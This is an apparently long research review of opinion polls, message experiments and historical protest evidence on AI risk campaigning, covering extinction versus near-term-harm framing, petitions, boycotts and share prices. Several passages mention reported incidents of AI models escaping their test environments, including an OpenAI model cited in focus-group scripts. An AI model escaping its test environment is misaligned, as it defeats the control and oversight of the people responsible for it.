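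Quinnipiac's figures are higher. In its March 2026 release, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 55% of the 1,397 adults surveyed between 19 and 23 March thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. Quinnipiac reports no such middle category, so people with mixed feelings have to pick a side or decline to answer. Both pollsters found that concern rose over roughly the same year, by 8 points in Gallup's survey and 11 in Quinnipiac's.

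Worry about jobs may also explain much of this rise. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in the same eleven months. Campaigners talked about jobs during that time, but so did employers, economists and people who had just lost their jobs.

### Before and after the September warnings

In September 2026, news outlets widely covered a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Comparing polls from late September with those from earlier in the year provides a rough test of whether such warnings change people's general view of AI.

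Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) provides a baseline for February, and an Economist/YouGov poll (YouGov, 2026) provides another for May.

| Question | Earlier result | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast (different pollsters) | 63%, Pew, February 2026; 71%, YouGov, May 2026 | 64%, AP-NORC |
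| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44% |

Quinnipiac asked before and after the warnings whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives. The result changed by only two points, which is well within sampling error. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points either way. If September's was similar, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. The warnings may have had an effect too small for the poll to detect, but a large effect is unlikely.

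The surveys also show no rise in the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, though the figures come from three organisations that offered different answer options. In Pew's survey, 63% said it was moving too fast and 16% said they were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises Pew's figure to 75%, which is higher than AP-NORC's in September. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast months before its developers said so.

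Views of the most serious risks seem to have changed more. YouGov headlined its Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a large increase since 2023, but most of it could have happened before September.

Quinnipiac's 73% does not show when the change happened, because its March release contains no figure for the same question. The nearest baseline is an early 2026 YouGov survey, which found 41% of Americans concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The 32-point gap does not measure a rise in concern, because YouGov's question did not name AI and asked about a technology that *will* end humanity. Quinnipiac asked about systems that could *potentially threaten* human survival, which is much easier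 to worry about.

Worry about extinction can rise while the "more harm than good" share stays the same, because the two questions are about different things. The September warnings were mostly about future systems escaping human control, and contained little new information about what AI was doing to people's work or their children's schools. Someone who finds a chatbot useful can still become afraid of future systems. People who already expected more harm than good would also give the same answer to that question even if they became more afraid.

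Suppose that 55 out of 100 people expected AI to do more harm than good in March, and the September news made 15 people newly worried about survival. If 12 of those 15 were already among the 55, and the other three don't join them because they still find AI useful in daily life, the number expecting more harm than good stays at 55. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the research on agenda-setting.

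The Annenberg Public Policy Center found something similar earlier in the year, with stronger evidence because the same 1,241 people answered both of its surveys. Between February–March and June–July, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 40%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Over the same period, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. This suggests that opinion on a specific issue can shift within months while overall opinion of AI stays about the same.

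The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign had begun in February. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI also barely changed between the two Annenberg surveys, from 78% to 76%. This is a weak test of the advertisements because most people had already heard plenty about AI, but it shows no sign of a large effect.

### Concern without salience

Far fewer people rank AI as an important issue than express concern about it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two. This implies that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of those who ranked AI that highly seem to have had some other reason.

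The figure is smaller still when voters have to bring up the subject themselves. Fewer than 0.5% did in the New York Times/Siena poll before the midterms. That poll asked for one issue and The Argument's allowed two, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But an open question measures what was already on people's minds, because it doesn't prompt them to think about AI by mentioning it.

The Argument goes too far in describing the 25% in its headline as people who "don't care". A voter may care about AI but rank it third, behind the cost of living and health care. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. For these people, AI gives little reason to choose one candidate over another. Others feel helpless, like the Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving vehicles and told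 the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks AI is still a theoretical danger for most voters and that opinion could move fast if the danger became real. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular but gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. If the comparison holds, campaigners have reason for encouragement, but they may depend on the kind of disaster they are trying to prevent. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs also worried that it would take a crisis to make AI salient to voters.

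Americans' use of AI has grown even though many worry about it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool by summer 2026, up from 50% in late 2024. Half of all respondents, and 48% of daily users, said they were worried about AI.

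People who worry about AI may still have good reasons to use it. Nearly a third of the employed people in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI. Others may think, correctly, that cancelling one subscription will not slow a frontier developer. But these reasons matter less to a company than revenue, and it can't easily tell worried customers who keep paying from satisfied ones.

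The Annenberg surveys provide one piece of contrary evidence. Between late winter and summer 2026, the share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. These changes are too large to be explained by sampling error alone. School holidays could account for some of the decline, but near-daily use also fell among people over 65, from 17% to 11%. Annenberg did not ask people why they had stopped, so the drop could come from worry, boredom or the season.

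### The ideological split

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was practically unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

The polls show a similar gap between parties. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said the same. The gap may have widened between May and September, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of Republicans.

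Clearer Thinking, by contrast, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. But its overall measure covered 16 concerns, so it could miss a political split over one of them. The study did find conservatives slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

Events alone do not explain the divergence very well. Both sides could read about models escaping their test environments, so if the news had frightened everyone, conservative concern should have risen too. The campaigns are not an obvious explanation either, because their organisers had made a particular effort to recruit conservatives. That effort may have stopped conservative concern from falling, but it did not raise it above its 2023 level.

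Party leaders' positions fit the pattern better. Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Ortutay and Sanders found Republicans more likely than Democrats to consider competition with countries like China highly important. People who support a president often adopt his views on subjects they have not thought much about, and opponents often take the opposite view. The Rutgers surveys show such a shift across the change of administration. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%, respectively. Overall confidence hardly changed because the two shifts cancelled out.

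The Rutgers researchers had finished their last survey by the start of August, so the September warnings can't have caused that reversal. Their sample of 5,154 adults came from volunteer online panels rather than random selection, which makes the exact levels less reliable but is unlikely to explain large shifts in opposite directions.

Timing still doesn't prove that party leaders were responsible. Democrats may distrust AI because they distrust the executives who have grown close to the administration, or because they care more about its environmental costs. Liberals and conservatives also use AI differently. YouGov (2026) found in March that very liberal Americans were more likely than very conservative ones to have tried AI (71% to 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% to 28%). Regular use might make people fear AI less, or people who fear it might avoid using it. The news may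 also have frightened conservatives while their leaders reassured them, leaving the average unchanged.

The partisan split has not yet spread to every policy question. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centre construction rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. People may rely less on politicians for guidance about data centres than about extinction, because neighbours can see a data centre and suspect that it raises their electricity bills.

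If fear of extinction becomes one party's position, campaigners' ability to influence companies through government will depend on which party holds power. A broad coalition that agrees on safety standards but disagrees about why they are necessary could be more useful to campaigners than a larger number of liberals who fear extinction.

### From poll answers to pressure on companies

Most of these poll questions don't mention any drawback for the respondent. When 86% of people support safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", the question mentions a drawback only for developers, and perhaps for the country. Support might be lower if the question mentioned a higher subscription fee or a delayed medical treatment. It might also stay high, since many people say they expect little good from AI in their own lives.

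A national average can also hide the views of the people who have the most influence over a company. A sample of 1,400 adults includes very few AI engineers, corporate software buyers or fund managers. If a campaign persuaded half of the engineers at one frontier developer to threaten to leave, the company would be in serious trouble, but the change would not show up in a national poll. A large majority of the public could also be worried while the people who buy AI for banks and hospitals care only about price and reliability.

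Before-and-after polls do not separate the effect of a campaign from that of everything else in the news. Recording who had seen a particular advertisement would not solve this, because people who watch a video about AI risk were probably already more interested in the subject.

Managers probably watch their own sales figures more closely than opinion polls. In 2026 they could see that three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in them, and that far more Americans were using AI than two years earlier. That evidence gave them more reason to worry about lawmakers than about customers.

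## Experiments on messages and news coverage

Unlike before-and-after polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a single message. Several teams have run them on messages about AI since 2024. Warnings about AI raise concern a little and sometimes also support for government action. But few people who say they will act go on to do so, and in the largest study no effect was detectable two months later.

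### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three pre-registered experiments, for which the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain through an online panel. One group read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content.

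In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The increase in the third experiment was 0.25 points. Both increases are small, about 6% or 7% of the scale's range.

Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read headlines about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, similar headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is the best evidence for the critics. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few stray results are to be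 expected.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that takes extinction risk seriously, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That is close to right for individual opinion. But participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

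The study's main weakness for judging campaigns is that people answered right after reading. The published results also cover only how dangerous people thought AI was, not what they would do.

### Which harms people say they would act on

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, and messages about children also did well. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups.

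This method only ranks the 18 messages against each other, so it can't show that any of them works. One would have come first even if all of them had left people unmoved. The study had no control group and didn't require participants to take any action. Three messages are also very few for judging a whole theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, people chose the theme as best and worst about equally often.

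In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme people find most compelling may therefore not be the one that leads them to join a protest.

In a pre-registered randomised trial from March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The organisation's director had described the plan in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025). The results appear in *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a post by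 a technology founder who wants campaigns to lead with near-term harms. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay hostile to such campaigns, describes what appears to be the same trial and also reports that the extinction message largely failed, while warfare and the environment did better.

The index is probably scaled relative to the best performer, since the top harm scores exactly 100. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and the actual gap between environmental harm and extinction could be much smaller than it looks. The share who signed after reading about each harm would be more informative, but the post gives only the overall figure. If the trial kept to Nadel's plan of eight groups, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in signing could easily be chance. The order of the harms in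 the middle of the table is therefore particularly uncertain.

Job loss ranked first in the American ranking but did only moderately well in the British one. National differences might explain this, but so might the choice of other messages to test, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental one.

According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, but this is a correlation, and people who were ready to act on AI may have been angrier to begin with. A much larger study of climate messages, *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action*, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 American adults. Advocacy increased most when a message provoked both negative emotions, such as anger or guilt, and positive ones, such as hope or pride. Anxiety, sadness and hope predicted action as well as anger did. Campaigns that only make people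 angry may therefore be less effective than they could be.

Extinction messages may also do badly partly because they are abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a message test in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only invented story, as the others came from news reports. Campaigners can apparently make a catastrophic risk vivid by telling one person's story, though a story about a chemical weapon is very different from one about human extinction.

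### From willingness to signatures

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also gave people a real petition and counted how many signed it. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician about AI, automation and work, rather than extinction. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

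| | No statement | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Willing to sign one of three petitions | 45% | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, but this was true only of the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a campaign message, persuaded people that politicians should act but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign.

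About 43% of all participants said they intended to sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Part of the drop occurred because the polling company would not allow a link to the petition until the end of the survey, when many people had probably lost interest. But real campaigns also lose supporters to small inconveniences, so 3% may be a more realistic guide than 43% to how many people would sign.

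The researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how each statement affected people's promises to sign, but not whether any of them led to more signatures. The British trial's much higher rate of signing may be due to an easier procedure, more recent news about AI or the way it chose its participants.

### A public talk and a set of focus groups

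Five headlines change few people's minds, but campaigners might expect more from an hour of argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

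The median rose 20 points mostly because of how the survey worked. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from a midpoint of 50% to a midpoint of 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after.

There was no control group, and people who attend an evening talk about extinction are not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and some of those who stayed may have wanted to give the answer he had just argued for.

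The most interesting result is that newcomers and experts responded differently to the talk. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the talk, estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, but afterwards newcomers tended to give higher ones. They may have learned the most. Alternatively, the arguments may have a strong effect on first hearing that later wears off, as it may already have done for everyone else. A second survey a few months later could have helped distinguish these explanations.

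The research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026, and describes them in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message while they listen. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a real incident from that summer, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. A catastrophe now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

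The groups can't establish how much this change helped, because Engagious doesn't say how many people took part and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI was making people "dumber", which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI was dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The groups still suggest that people who distrust technology executives may believe an account of an event when they would not believe a warning. Researchers could test this hypothesis by giving a few thousand people scripts that differ only in whether they describe an event or give a warning.

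### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners have used these studies to argue about what they should tell the public first. Some critics reject talk of extinction altogether. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called such narratives fearmongering and "not constructive". In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender call for AI policy based on sound research and complain that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories and is full of hype. These critics would object to extinction warnings even if the warnings worked perfectly, so message tests can't settle their disagreement with the campaigners.

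Other people accept that AI could cause extinction but think it is a bad subject to open with. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming a child, but has no experience that would help them imagine machines taking over the world. The researchers inferred this from general psychology and did not test it on AI messages. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, since they count it as a success. They explain that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

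The founder who reported the British trial also argues that concern about near-term harms can lead to laws requiring testing, incident reporting and independent oversight. Regulators would need many of the same measures to deal with catastrophic risks, and lawmakers can extend a law once it exists. If this is right, a campaign about children or jobs could do more to prevent a catastrophe than a campaign about catastrophe that few people join. The founder calls the overlap between rules for near-term harms and rules for catastrophic risks the "least proven claim" in the argument.

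People who join a campaign because of a particular harm may ask for action on that harm. The experiment by Battiston and colleagues provides some support for this. Reading a pessimistic statement about jobs made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their views on government action. They were also significantly more likely to favour a tax on robots than people who read an optimistic version. A robot tax might help workers, but it would not stop a model from escaping human control. Similarly, a company could satisfy opponents of a data centre by using less water or building elsewhere, and still train its next model on schedule.

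A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the British index measured numbers of people, so that an environmental message recruited 1,000 supporters for every 140 recruited by an extinction message. If 5% of the environmental supporters then pressed for rules on frontier developers, that would be 50 people. The extinction message would match this if about 36% of its supporters did the same. That seems quite achievable, since they would have joined because they wanted such rules.

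Some campaigners hope that people who join because they worry about jobs or deepfakes will later worry about extinction too. None of these experiments tests whether they do. Supporters may also lose trust in the organisers if they discover that the organisers played down their own main concern.

The choice also depends on the audience. The founder credits ControlAI's three-person team with using extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures publicly. There was no comparison group, so the team's persistence or the politicians' existing views may explain its success. But message tests on the general public are weak evidence about how to persuade politicians or AI engineers, who may have the time and knowledge to follow a longer argument.

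Participants in the focus groups supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a way for companies to switch off a system in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, then discussing the escaped model, future dangers and finally the rules. A campaign could thus open with jobs or children and still ask for independent testing of frontier models. This would address much of the worry about irrelevant demands, provided that supporters stay interested in testing when a politician offers them help with jobs instead.

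Current evidence favors opening a mass petition with near-term harms rather than extinction, and the campaign should choose a demand that applies to frontier developers. There is much less evidence either for or against opening with extinction when the audience is small and well informed.

### Effects outside a survey

Participants in survey experiments, who are often paid, read messages they would otherwise scroll past. The best experiment on news coverage avoided this problem by changing the news itself. King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them influence when certain stories appeared. Small groups of outlets agreed to publish articles on the same policy area in the same week, which the researchers chose at random. The researchers then compared online discussion of the subject that week with discussion in a similar week without the articles.

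The 63% increase is measured against a single day's volume and was spread over a week, so discussion rose by about 9% a day on average. That is a lot for a few articles in minor outlets. If AI stories work in the same way, campaigners could get more people to talk about AI without buying advertising by helping several outlets publish at once. But the researchers measured posts on Twitter, whose users talk about politics more than most people do, and posting about a subject is an easy form of action.

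News about protests can also raise the salience of an issue. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* used 100 mainstream British articles about disruptive environmental protests, selected at random with more weight given to widely read ones. The researchers showed each article to 26 people and compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read none. The readers were more likely to mention the environment as an issue. Because journalists wrote the articles for ordinary readers, including unsympathetic ones, this is a fairer test of publicity than showing people a message written by campaigners, though it only covers people who read an article to the end.

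A field trial of advertising gives good reason to doubt what people say about their own motives. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test advertisements on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. In the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, especially with pictures of the effects of climate change. Trippenbach and colleagues also relied on people's own judgements of which messages would move them, so their ranking might not hold in a field trial. Nadel's proposal listed this problem first among the ways the British project could fail. The field trial also doesn't show whether people who click on an advertisement would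 attend a protest, which takes much more effort.

Research on election campaigns gives little reason to expect paid messages to change minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact long before the election could change people's minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the change faded before election day.

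*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from 59 experiments with about 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect varied little with who paid for the advertisement, what it said or who watched it.

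AI campaigners have some reason to expect better results than political advertisers. By the autumn of 2016, Americans had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and most voters in a general election stay loyal to a party. Far fewer people have firm opinions about AI. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines had more than five times the effect of the average political advertisement, although the researchers measured a different kind of opinion. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. This advantage could disappear if AI becomes a party issue, as surveys of liberals and conservatives suggest it might.

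### Fading effects, replies and expected answers

A message's effect can decay as people forget it or hear other things that matter more to them. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in support for government action or for any particular policy. With four groups and so many people missing, the second survey could not have detected a small effect. A third of the original 6.7-point effect, for example, would be about two points, well within sampling error. But most of the effect had probably gone. Any campaign has to compete with other news, which in those months included an American election and the collapse of the German government.

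The effects of longer conversations do not reliably last either. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes two studies in which people became less sceptical about climate change after discussing it with ChatGPT. About 36% of the effect remained after a month in one study, but the effect disappeared within two weeks in the other.

If an effect kept losing 64% of its strength each month, only about 5% would be left after three months. Campaigners would have to repeat their message constantly or time it just before a vote or a company decision. The effect may fade more slowly in people who acted on the message. A supporter who has joined a local group, for example, will keep hearing about the subject even after forgetting the video that first interested them. Follow-up opinion surveys would miss some of this benefit.

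Most experiments also show people one side of an argument, while companies can answer a real campaign with messages of their own. Battiston and colleagues tested a balanced statement that gave both sides. It increased support for government action by 4.0 points, almost exactly the sum of the pessimistic statement's increase of 6.7 and the optimistic statement's decrease of 2.6. An optimistic reply of equal length therefore left about 60% of the pessimistic statement's effect on policy opinion. But the balanced statement also made people less willing to sign a petition. Companies may be able to discourage action by persuading people that the matter is too uncertain, even if they don't win the argument.

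Others are already testing messages favourable to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two pre-registered experiments in which telling people about scientific consensus increased their support for AI. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which the consultancy Teneo tested which arguments change British attitudes to AI. But participants in the Engagious focus groups did not believe many of the promises about health, food and economic growth, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious was looking for a message in support of safety rules, however, and may not have written the strongest case for the other side.

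Some participants also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who is asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe right after reading five headlines about extinction can guess what the study is about. If they raise their answer to be helpful, the experiment records a change in belief that never happened. The problem is probably worse at a public event with the speaker in the room, even when the survey is anonymous. A control group does not remove it, because its members have not received the same hint. Using real petitions helps, because signing one takes more effort than choosing a higher number on a scale. Field trials in which people don't know they are taking part also help.

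These studies measure opinions, promises, clicks, posts and signatures, all of which a company could ignore, rather than company behaviour. Campaigners could get somewhat closer to measuring that behaviour by advertising in randomly chosen cities and working with a company or a payments firm to count cancelled subscriptions there. This would show whether a campaign can cost a developer money, but not how the developer responds, because managers decide on training runs and releases for the whole company, not city by city.

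## Evidence from earlier industries and technologies

Activists have protested against hundreds of American companies since the 1960s. Protests and boycotts have often cost companies a little money and sometimes won concessions, most of them inexpensive. Whole industries have seldom given up a technology, and when they did, public pressure was never the only reason.

### Protests and share prices

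Between 1962 and 1990, the New York Times reported 342 protests against listed American companies whose daily share prices are available. For each protest, researchers used the company's earlier share prices to predict how its shares would move with the market. They then compared the prediction with how the shares actually moved from 20 days before the protest to five days after. On average, the shares did about 1% worse than predicted.

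This probably overstates the effect. Some of the companies also announced layoffs, lawsuits or earnings in the same weeks, and without those cases the shortfall was only 0.4%. Trouble at a company can also cause both a protest and a fall in its shares. But even over just the day of the protest and the day before, shares did about 0.3% worse than predicted, which is harder to explain that way.

For a company worth $500 billion, 0.4% is $2 billion. Shareholders lose that on paper, but the company itself pays nothing. A developer would hardly stop training new models for six months to avoid that loss.

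Investors reacted much more strongly to protests about some subjects than others. Shares did about 4 percentage points worse when a protest concerned labour issues, and 5.5 points worse when it concerned consumer issues. Environmental and moral issues had no clear effect, and neither did the number of protesters. Each extra paragraph in the New York Times article about a protest was associated with a further loss of 0.1 points. Companies that the newspaper had often covered before lost less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults.

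On this evidence, investors would react little to a protest against a frontier developer over extinction risk. Extinction risk is neither a labour nor a consumer issue, and the press already covers these companies constantly. A protest about a chatbot that harms children might worry investors more.

Protesters tended to choose large companies in poor financial shape, whose shares might have fallen anyway. Adjusting for each company's chance of becoming a target hardly changed the results, but the researchers could only adjust for things they could measure, such as size, cash flow and earlier protests.

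### Which boycotts win concessions

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, which had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded, and earlier falls in sales made no significant difference.

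*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. The rate for all boycotts is almost certainly lower, since many get no national newspaper coverage. Journalists may also write more about boycotts that are already working, or about companies that have done something especially bad. In either case, coverage would predict concessions without causing all of them.

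Boycotts seldom work by reducing sales. In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that people keep buying from habit and that the boycotters may never have been customers, as when animal rights activists boycott a fried chicken chain. One exception was a Chinese boycott in 2008 that measurably reduced the market share of French brands. But King thinks most companies fear for their reputation, which would explain why media coverage matters so much.

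Many of the concessions are inexpensive. In 2001, Toyota withdrew a television advertisement that civil rights campaigners considered racist. It also made a more expensive promise, to increase its spending on minority-owned businesses by 35%. Neither step affected its ability to design and sell cars.

Some companies try to improve their image instead of conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 activist boycotts of listed companies from 1990 to 2005. They counted each company's press releases about good works, such as charity or environmental programmes, in the six months before the boycott began and the six months after. They matched each company with one that faced no boycott but had a similar size, reputation and number of such press releases. The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 to 3.4 releases, while the others' average fell from 2.6 to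 about 2.4.

None of the later press releases mentioned the boycott. They were no more likely than the earlier ones to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. The companies apparently publicised their good works more without doing much more of them. An AI developer that answers its critics by publicising an education programme would fit this pattern.

Small corporate reforms can still lead to larger ones. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change* describes research on 300 large corporations, in which the companies that activists targeted most often were also the most likely to take first steps, such as publishing a social responsibility report or creating a board committee, that led to broader reforms. But activists may also have kept returning to companies that had already shown some willingness to change. AI safety frameworks could be a similar first step toward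 broader reforms.

The way activists choose targets makes all these results difficult to apply to other companies. If activists pick companies that are likely to give in, the success rate overstates what a campaign could achieve elsewhere. Companies that change their policies early to avoid becoming targets bias the results the other way. Baron (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2003) compares these companies to Congress, which changes many bills to avoid a president's veto.

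Boycotts may also have become less effective since these studies. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) reports that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, and argues that the growing number of boycotts since then overwhelms the public. King suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to wait for a controversy to pass.

### Three technologies under public pressure

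Boycotts usually target one practice at one company, whereas some AI campaigners want a whole industry to stop or slow down. The campaigns against nuclear power, genetically modified food and ozone-depleting chemicals are closer comparisons.

| | Nuclear power in the United States | Genetically modified food in Europe | Ozone-depleting chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What informed the public | Protests at building sites; the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 | Campaigns and press coverage, 1996 to 1999 | A scientific warning in 1974; the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 |
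| What companies did | Ordered no reactors for decades after 1978 and cancelled many | Removed the ingredients from food, mostly in 1998 and 1999 | Changed aerosols from 1975; the largest producer agreed to a full phase-out in 1988 |
| What law did | Tightened safety rules, especially after 1979 | Required labels from 1998; approvals stopped until 2004 | US aerosol ban in 1978; international treaty in 1987 |
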